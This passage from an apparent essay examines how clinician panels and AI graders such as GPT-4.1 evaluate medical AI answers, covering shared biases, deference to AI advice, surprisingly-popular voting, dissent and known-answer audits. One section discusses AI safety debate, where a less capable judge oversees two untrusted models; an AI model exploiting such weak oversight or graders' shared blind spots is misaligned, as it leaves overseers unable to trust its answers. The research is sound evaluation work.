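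Suppose a rubric about cancer screening gives 8 points for recommending the test, 5 for citing evidence that it works and 3 for mentioning false alarms. An answer that recommends the test because of better five-year survival earns 13 of the 16 points. An answer that mentions false alarms but explains that no trial has shown fewer deaths earns 3. The doctor who wrote the rubric never saw either answer, but GPT-4.1, grading with that rubric, will now give points to every model that makes the survival argument. Fixing the criteria in advance does prevent the doctor from changing them in response to a fluent answer.

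A newer test, HealthBench Professional, uses clinicians' own questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its 525 cases. In each case, a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is adjusted for length, which can influence automated graders. Clinicians' questions are realistic, but they may reveal what the clinician believes.

Rubrics can also reward the habits of the places where their writers work. *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench's criteria are in English and cover no guidelines specific to China. A model that followed Chinese practice could therefore lose points for advice that a doctor in Beijing would approve. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a related objection by Mutisya and colleagues, who suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of version-controlled guidelines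 may increase disagreement among graders.

In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also call handwritten rubrics subjective. They had an AI system derive 1,691 criteria for 92 questions, starting from a lung cancer guideline. This reduces the influence of any one doctor's habits. But they checked their automated questions partly by measuring agreement with clinicians, which was 90%. A belief shared by those clinicians and the people who wrote the guideline could therefore pass the check.

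### Asking for the consensus

Some evaluations have asked clinicians directly about consensus. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, cite a 2025 evaluation that asked clinicians which answer "better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community". Kaul and Khurshid object that the replies measure agreement among professionals, not benefit to patients.

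Asking whether an answer reflects the consensus creates a further problem, because even graders who think the consensus is wrong must give credit to an answer that repeats it. In 1995, a doctor who doubted that hormones prevent heart disease would still have had to say that an answer recommending them reflected the consensus. If asked instead whether the treatment would help the patient, that doctor could at least have objected.

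Kaul and Khurshid accept that clinicians should judge some things, such as empathy and respect for social norms. They object to having clinicians judge treatments, whose effects researchers can measure. They used an AI model to classify 789 studies that had tested language models on treatment decisions, then checked its work. In 702 of the studies, the standard for a correct answer was a guideline or human opinion. Another 47 used records of what happened to real patients, and only four used randomised trials.

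### When the criteria match the guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid also checked the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against guidelines and similar authoritative documents. An AI model did most of the sorting, and they verified its results by hand.

| What the guideline contains | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage that supports the criterion | 881 |
| Nothing on the point | 67 |
| A passage that contradicts the criterion | 28 |
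| A statement that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| Not applicable, because the criterion is not clinical | 150 |

Guidelines therefore supported 89% of the clinical criteria, or 86% after allowing for sorting errors. This is partly reassuring because most of the criteria can't be just their writers' personal habits. Guidelines can also be ahead of the profession. Most of the gynaecologists in the ovarian screening survey recommended a test that their own college advised against, so a rubric based on the college's advice would have marked down the advice most of them gave patients.

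But a guideline is a written consensus of experts. A rubric based on the 1992 guidance on hormones would have rewarded the wrong answer, and a check like this one would have classed its criteria as supported. The 28 contradicted criteria are also ambiguous, because the doctors who wrote them may have been mistaken or may have known about a trial that the guideline's authors had not yet considered.

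Doctors also seem to follow guidelines more closely when they write criteria than when they treat patients. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which only about 55% to 60% of care followed guidelines. They suspect that experts given an abstract grading task defer to documents instead of drawing on their full experience. They acknowledge that some of the gap must come from doctors who are out of date. But they also cite a study suggesting that doctors may follow guidelines less when treating their own relatives, which is hard to attribute to ignorance.

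One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples shows what a grader could miss by relying on guidelines. An 87-year-old woman with heart disease was taking diltiazem, which made her feet swell, and furosemide, which reduces swelling but was worsening her low potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and successfully treated both her heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, instead recommended more furosemide and several additional drugs. A grader who compared each recommendation with a heart failure guideline could easily have approved this plan, because guidelines don't usually cover side effects that doctors have mistaken for disease. This is only one case, though, and Kaul and Khurshid chose it to make this point.

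### Two physicians and an automated grader

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 cases from this test in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians had each judged whether an answer was factually accurate.

| | Both physicians said accurate | Physicians disagreed | Both physicians said inaccurate |
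|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 said accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 said inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three gave the same verdict in 66% of the cases. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 66% if it was wrong in all the others and 100% if it was right in all of them, but its agreement with the physicians is the same either way.

Even this range assumes that all three were right whenever they agreed, so it leaves out any false belief that they share.

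In the same counts, when one physician called an answer inaccurate, the other agreed only 42% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 29% of the time. The two physicians gave the same verdict in 75% of cases, but mostly because they judged most answers accurate. Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for this, is about 0.26. Some of the objections made by one physician alone were probably mistaken, but whenever one was right, the other physician and GPT-4.1 had missed an error.

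### What disagreement says about shared bias

Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases across all the criteria in OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1, which may make it seem unlikely that they share a bias. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the reasons and found that differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the physicians' verdicts, while differences in the physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, each physician's reaction to it, and chance, but their analysis could not separate these three.

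Borgohain and Mariathas found no clear difference in disagreement rates between any two medical specialties. Physicians also seemed to disagree as often about cases in their own specialty as about other cases, but this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and split over those in between.

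Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This is surprising, since one would expect more disagreement where the evidence is unclear. Perhaps the doctors had all learned the same conventional answer, which would fit with a shared bias. Or perhaps the criteria covered only whether the answer mentioned the uncertainty, which is easy to check.

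The three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues, whose reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, differed much more in strictness, with Expert A's ratings averaging 4.19 and Expert C's 3.64. The three disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention deficit disorder, although mistakes about suicide are far more dangerous.

But much of what they disagreed about was how an AI ought to behave, such as whether it must remind users that it is an AI, and people who disagree about that can still share a false belief about facts. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Psychiatrists with opposite views on such reminders could all overestimate how well they can tell which patients are at risk.

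A bias can also be common enough to mislead a panel even when its members disagree often. If 76% of doctors accept the survival argument, two doctors picked at random will disagree about it 36% of the time, well above the 22.5% in the HealthBench data. A majority of a randomly picked panel of nine would still approve the argument 96% of the time. Disagreement therefore shows that some doctors reject a belief, but most may still hold it.

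### Citations that made wrong advice convincing

Researchers can test error detection more directly by recording what doctors think and then showing them wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the textbook and guideline passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

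CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians sometimes abandoned a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions (92%) where they thought that none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought that at least one did.

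These physicians did not share CORA's error beforehand, so the switches show deference, either to CORA or to the evidence it seemed to have. They don't prove that the citations caused the deference, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to find support for CORA's. The groups were also small. Still, a drop from 92% to 35% is large, and the physicians were not simply trusting a famous source, because the researchers had hidden the names of the textbooks and guidelines.

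The study also contains evidence about errors that physicians made before they saw any advice, which readers can work out from the published counts.

| | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong before seeing its answer | 27% | 48% |
| Physician was wrong after seeing its answer | 10% | 66% |

Physicians were more likely to be wrong on the questions that CORA also got wrong. In 44 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice, the physician was already wrong before seeing the advice, and none of those 44 ended with the right answer. In another 17, the physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. So in 72% of the 61 decisions that ended in error after wrong advice, the physician had been wrong from the start.

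This suggests that deference was the smaller problem, as it seemed to be in the pathology study. But the published counts don't show how often the physician and CORA had chosen the same wrong option. A physician who picked one wrong diagnosis and saw CORA pick another may have lacked the knowledge to find the right one. The counts also don't show whether many physicians made the same mistake, which a shared bias would require.

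Training people to use AI does not necessarily stop them from deferring to it. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate, even though the doctors had been trained in AI literacy. Some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, because an AI can't lower accuracy just by repeating what doctors already believe.

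### The order of judgement and advice

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when they read its explanation first. This is a problem for panels because graders usually read the AI's answer before working out their own. Asking them to answer the question first would reduce deference, but would not correct a mistaken belief they already hold.

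Doctors can also give an AI's advice too little weight and still treat its agreement with them as stronger evidence than it is. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of what they already knew.

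Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis and an AI that is right 80% of the time agrees. If the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, the doctor should now be about 90% sure. If the AI has learned to reason exactly as the doctor does, its agreement adds no evidence and the doctor should still be 70% sure. A doctor who wrongly assumes independence will be overconfident whenever both have learned the same error from the same textbook. Misplaced trust in the AI would then strengthen a belief the doctor already held, which is different from pure deference.

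### Planted errors in teaching reviews

*EduPanel* tested people with teaching experience, not clinicians. Twelve raters first scored 12 teaching videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been falsified by at least two points. The raters caught 44% of the falsified scores, ranging from 29% of two-point errors to 55% of four-point errors. They caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than too harsh (40%).

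The raters rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, so the misses are not strong evidence of deference. The misses don't show a shared belief either, because the researchers did not choose the errors to suit what teachers believe. The researchers also excluded any planted error that a rater could not verify from the video, so the 44% leaves out the errors that are hardest for a panel to notice, those that require knowing a fact the panel was not given.

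One such error turned up by accident. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of division, when they actually copy it beforehand. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they worked alone, though one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge. If each had independently had a 44% chance of noticing the mistake, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 1,000 times. They all missed it because they lacked the same fact. The AI judge, which did not have this gap, pointed out the mistake.

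### The same wrong grade with two labels

An experiment on Greek teachers separates deference from shared belief more clearly. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. They separately randomised whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part, and that in one version the marks on the page added up to eight but the grade was five, so the teachers could see everything they needed to correct it.

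According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates whether or not the grades were labelled as coming from an AI. But they were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it, which widened the gap in grading fairness by 22%. Both groups saw the same work and the same grade, so teachers' beliefs about the work can't explain the difference. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred to the AI most.

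This is clear evidence of deference, but only to harsh grades. Megalokonomou suggests that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. If many teachers do, that is itself a shared bias, which a strict AI grader could exploit. Hiding the label should remove the effect.

None of these experiments varied how well advice fits a profession's bias while keeping its quality the same. Goulas and colleagues kept the error the same and changed who had supposedly made it. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to accept a wrong answer when its evidence looked good to them, but relied on the physicians' own judgments of the evidence. They propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with citations that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, to test whether apparent support causes deference. To test for a shared bias, researchers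 would also need two equally wrong answers, only one of which appeals to something the profession already believes.

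## Remedies: dissent, adversarial panels and questions with known answers

Adding statisticians to a panel of doctors, or showing the doctors a fact box, works best when the organisers already suspect what the doctors will get wrong. Often they don't, but they can still look for members who privately disagree, bring in someone to argue against an answer, or test the panel on questions they already know the answers to.

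### Asking raters to predict each other's votes

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a voting rule that can let an informed minority win. Each person answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city, and they expect almost everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups predict many yes votes. The actual number is lower than predicted, so the method selects "no".

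The same thing could happen with the survival argument. Suppose we ask a large group of doctors whether better five-year survival proves that a screening test saves lives. As in the US survey, 76% say yes, and they predict that 92% of their colleagues will too. The other 24% know that this is a common mistake and predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is $0.76 \times 92 + 0.24 \times 75$, or about 88%, which leaves about 12% for "no". Since 24% say no, twice the predicted share, "no" wins.

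Prelec and colleagues justify the rule by imagining two possible worlds. In one, better survival proves that screening works, and perhaps 95% of doctors say so. In the other, it doesn't prove this, and only 76% say it does, because some doctors have learned why it doesn't. Doctors who aren't sure which world they live in will predict something between 76% and 95%. The actual vote will therefore be lower than they predict if the true answer is no, and higher if it is yes. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for a very large group of people who reason perfectly, the rule always picks the best answer given the available evidence. They also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can do this.

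Real doctors may not make the predictions that the rule needs. The table shows how the result changes.

| What the doctors believe about each other | Actual yes votes | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who see the flaw know that few others do | 76% | 88% | No |
| Those who see the flaw think that most others do too | 76% | 75% | Yes |
| Everyone knows how the profession is divided | 76% | 76% | Neither |
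| Nobody sees the flaw, but everyone expects a few objections | 100% | 95% | Yes |

The last row is the most serious failure, because there is no informed minority for the rule to detect. The rule even makes the wrong answer look better supported than expected. The third row might occur in a well-known dispute between two schools of thought, where each side can predict the other's votes. So the rule is best suited to cases where some members know a fact that the others don't.

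Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, which covered 300 different questions because some groups answered the same ones. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Errors fell by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In one test, 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant, and the rule matched the biopsy results better than a majority vote did.

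Their test on art prices is more relevant to shared bias. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 90 modern works. They tended to guess low, which is sensible for one person pricing an unfamiliar work, since expensive works are rare. But when the professionals vote, this caution is counted once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. The new rule removed this bias by, in effect, judging a work expensive if only about a quarter of the professionals voted that way.

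The rule has been less successful at predicting events. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020), students who used it to predict American football games did slightly worse than a majority vote. Among the students who knew most about football, it did better by two or three games out of 216. It also had a small advantage among people who knew a lot about politics or basketball. But a website's statistical forecasts were more accurate than the rule in all three studies, so where good outside data exist, using them probably helps more than improving how votes are counted.

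On a small panel, one mistaken objection could also overturn a sound answer. With the predictions in the first row of the table, a single objector on a panel of nine is enough to make "no" win. One objector would not be enough if the members had predicted less support for the sound answer.

Replacing the experts with AI models is unlikely to help. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, collected 125 answers to each question from five language models. The models rarely included a minority that knew the truth and expected the majority to be wrong. On a small set of very hard yes-or-no questions, the rule's answer was wrong 80% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges shared so many errors that they were only about as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

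The rule takes little extra work to try with human raters, because it adds one question per answer. It is simplest to use on yes-or-no questions, so organisers would do better to ask whether a particular claim is true than for a mark out of five. It can't supply evidence that nobody has, such as the death rate on flecainide before the CAST trial.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Discussion can also bring out knowledge that a vote hides, as long as somebody objects. Organisers of an adversarial panel can assign a member to play devil's advocate or choose someone who sincerely disagrees.

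Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people, like her, favoured a low amount. In some groups another person argued for a high amount, either as a real opinion or in a role the experimenter had assigned. The researchers had written the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both versions.

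*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison of this kind, in which devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissent again worked better than devil's advocacy, whether or not people knew what the advocate really believed.

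In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth says people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere challenge to a majority makes others freer to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. A doctor on a panel who raises a mistaken objection might therefore encourage a quieter colleague to mention a real flaw.

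These experiments measured how people thought, not how often they reached the right answer. They also gave the dissenter a ready-made argument, whereas a devil's advocate on a real panel has to find one, and may find only weak objections if they share the panel's ignorance. A cardiologist assigned to argue against flecainide in 1987 could have mentioned its known side effects and the lack of a trial, but not the deaths that the trial later revealed.

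Assigning an advocate should work better against a rule of thumb, such as the statisticians' guesses about sample size, because the advocate already knows the relevant facts and only needs a reason to use them. But general reminders to think again may not be enough. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which prompting medical students to stop and consider alternatives, a technique called cognitive forcing, did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

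Organisers can find sincere dissenters by collecting private ratings before the meeting, as in the RAND method, and asking whoever gave an answer the lowest score to speak first. This takes little extra work, but at least one member has to disagree. Members should also give their final ratings privately, because pressure to agree may otherwise silence the dissenter. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note the same danger in groups of AI models.

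### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a question investigate it together. They agree in advance on a method and on what result would count against each side, and they often ask a neutral person to settle disputes. Kahneman and Klein wrote their article on expert intuition in this spirit, though they reviewed existing research instead of running a new experiment.

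A doctor who favours screening and an epidemiologist who doubts it could write a rubric together before seeing any AI answers. They would have to decide whether an answer deserves points for citing better survival. If they agreed that only lower mortality counts, the doctor could not easily lower that standard later for an answer he or she liked. Koehler's parapsychologists and sceptics could also have agreed on what counts as a sound telepathy experiment before learning whether it had succeeded. They would have kept their beliefs but found it harder to judge the methods by the result.

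This makes adversarial collaboration a promising remedy for commitment to a theory. The case for using it on panels rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Negotiating every criterion would be slow, so it makes most sense for a rubric that will grade thousands of answers. Adversarial collaboration also needs two sides, and in 1995 the organisers might not have realised that there was anything to dispute about hormones and heart disease.

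### Debate before a judge

AI safety researchers have proposed structured debates in which two copies of a powerful but untrusted AI model defend opposite answers and a less capable judge, such as a person, picks the winner. The method works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones.

Debate could help when the judge is missing a fact, because one model can supply it. If one cites better survival, the other can reply that screening changes the date of diagnosis. However, when Wegwarth and colleagues gave doctors a note about survival, more of them became keener on the test than became less keen. Unlike a printed note, a debater can answer the doctor's objections. But the opposing model can answer too, and a judge who already believes the survival argument will start out agreeing with that model.

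*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The single adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. A good AI model is right much more often, so trusting it is harder to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar method did better than judges who simply heard a leading model argue for its best answer.

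The first experiment tested a very short form of debate. 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with it and 73% for people who also saw both arguments. So even with the arguments, people did no better than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

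The main experiment tested a different kind of help. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated the chance that each answer was right. They then saw the answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of the freelancers, the assisted group, also received the model's suggestions for checking that answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate.

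The assisted group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so the suggestions gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people in both groups became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident again after their research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert discover the mistake.

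Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, but some of it may have been reasonable. Suppose a person doing research finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and mistakenly thinks they have found one for 5% of right answers. If they start out 75% sure of an answer and find no contradiction, they should become about 80% sure. Since they would find no contradiction for 70% of wrong answers, their confidence would rise for most of those too, even without bias. Still, to be a useful check, the 20 minutes of research needed to expose more of the errors.

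The participants in these experiments were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues say the bias might be weaker among people who find the answers easier to evaluate. The researchers tested only simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and did not test debates with several rounds. They warn that their results provide little evidence about more sophisticated ways of supervising AI.

The participants' bias was also a general trust in the model, not a belief shared by a profession. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. They suspect that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy fails for a panel of experts who share a bias, because they will rely on a false belief that they think is knowledge.

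### Mixing in questions with known answers

A known-answer test checks a panel's judgments against facts. The organisers mix advice whose outcome they know into the answers the panel is already grading, without telling the raters which is which. For example, they could choose 20 treatments that later trials reversed and 20 that later trials confirmed, and write a recommendation for each using only the evidence available before the trial. The dermatologists who judged biopsied lesions and the fire investigators in Las Vegas took simpler tests of this kind.

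If a panel approved 17 of the 20 confirmed treatments and 16 of the 20 reversed ones, it would barely be telling them apart, however well its members agreed. With only 20 reversed treatments, the 95% interval for the panel's approval rate on them would run from 58% to 92%, so a test of this size is too small to measure a modest problem, though it can reveal a serious one.

Grading forty more answers would have added only 11% to the workload of the psychiatrists who each rated 360. Reconstructing the evidence as it stood in 1987 or 1995 would probably take more work. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, note that forecasters often use past questions with known outcomes to identify experts, but that such records are often unavailable. Organisers can also use the questions with known answers to test different ways of combining the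 ratings. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting method on trusted examples before applying it to new ones.

The organisers could ask the raters how likely it is that a large trial would find a benefit, rather than marking each approval right or wrong, because approving a treatment that later failed may have been reasonable. A panel that gave an average of 85% both to treatments that worked and to treatments that failed could not tell them apart. Perhaps nobody could have with the evidence of the time, but if statisticians given the same material did much better, that would suggest a problem with the panel.

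### Raters who remember the answer

Many cardiologists know what happened in CAST, so they would reject flecainide from memory. If half of a panel recognises such a case and rejects it, and the other half approves it 80% of the time, the panel's approval rate is 40%. The panel would then look much better at judging unfamiliar advice than it is.

Organisers can ask raters afterwards which cases they recognised and exclude those ratings. They can also pick less famous examples from the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, or hide the disease, as Wegwarth and colleagues did with prostate cancer. Hiding the disease suits the survival argument, because the mistake is the same for any cancer. It suits flecainide less well, because a cardiologist's belief in suppressing extra heartbeats can't affect the rating of an answer that no longer mentions the heart.

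Organisers can avoid the problem by using trials that have not yet reported results. The panel rates advice that one of these trials is testing, and the organisers compare the ratings with the results when they arrive. A company that plans to release a model next month can't wait for the results, but a panel that works for several years could build up a useful record.

Past errors may not resemble present ones. Many doctors learned from CAST to distrust treatments that improve a measurement but haven't been shown to help patients live longer, so a panel today might reject the mistakes of the 1980s and still approve those of its own time. A test built from reversals also includes only the errors that somebody eventually investigated. For both reasons, failing such a test is stronger evidence against a panel than passing is in its favor.

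Tests also become less reliable with reuse. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once its results guide changes to a system. The same problem would arise if human raters learned which test answers they had misjudged, since they might remember those cases without getting better at judging new ones.

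Unlike the remedies that rely on dissent, a known-answer test can detect a bias that every panel member holds, because the outcome of a trial doesn't depend on what the panel believes. The test doesn't remove the bias, but the organisers can correct for the errors they thought to test. If the panel overrates the survival argument by 3 points on the test answers, the organisers could subtract 3 points from its scores for other answers that make the same argument.

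### Reviewing cases where everyone agrees

When an AI judge and a clinician grade the same answers, sending only their disagreements to another expert leaves any errors the two share undiscovered. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend also reviewing a random sample of the cases where the two agreed. These reviewers should not know the AI judge's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

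In the HealthBench data that Kaul and Khurshid examined, GPT-4.1 and two physicians agreed about an answer's accuracy in 3,380 cases. If 5% of these shared verdicts were wrong, auditors who could recognise every mistake would find about ten in a random sample of 200. If they found none, the organisers could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1.5%. The audit would require 200 careful reviews, most of which would only confirm the original verdict.

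Reviewing cases of agreement is so far a recommendation, and its benefit has not yet been measured. But Abou Mrad and colleagues give good reasons not to be reassured when AI judges agree. In an evaluation of advice about children's health, AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

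The result of the review also depends on who carries it out. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, three urologists used the same guidelines to decide which of an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations were meaningful. They agreed so little that the AI's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion the researchers treated as correct.

### Counting the errors that clinicians and models share

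Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit for hospitals considering an AI model. Clinicians first record their own diagnosis and plan for each case. The hospital then gives the same information to the model, whose settings must stay fixed during the audit. Finally, evaluators compare both answers with a reference standard they chose beforehand. The results below are from an invented example with 1,000 cases.

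| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in $0.095 \times 0.075$, or 0.71%, of cases. The observed figure is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high. Clinicians are wrong in 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong, compared with 9.5% of all cases. The correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.10, so even a weak correlation can double the number of joint errors.

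This doesn't prove a shared bias, because a clinician and a model can both get a difficult case wrong for different reasons, as Amoei and colleagues acknowledge. It would help to check whether they gave the same wrong answer.

A convincing result would need a very large audit. Amoei and colleagues give the example of a hospital rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. In 1,000 cases, independence predicts about seven joint errors, so this limit allows only eight. The hospital must also be confident that the true rate is below the limit. At the error rates in the example, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer in 20,000 cases, though a smaller audit could still reveal a large overlap. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has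 published a breakdown of joint errors for a hospital's own cases.

Both kinds of audit need a reference standard, which may contain the same error as the panel. The audit would then count the shared mistake as a correct answer. Suppose the clinician, the model and the reference are all wrong in the same way in another 3% of the cases in the example. The true rate of joint error is then 4.5%, 3.4 times what independence would predict, but the measured rate is still 1.5%.

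If the standard is mistaken, anyone who was right would also be marked wrong. Records of patients' outcomes are a safer standard for judging treatments, especially when they come from a randomised trial.
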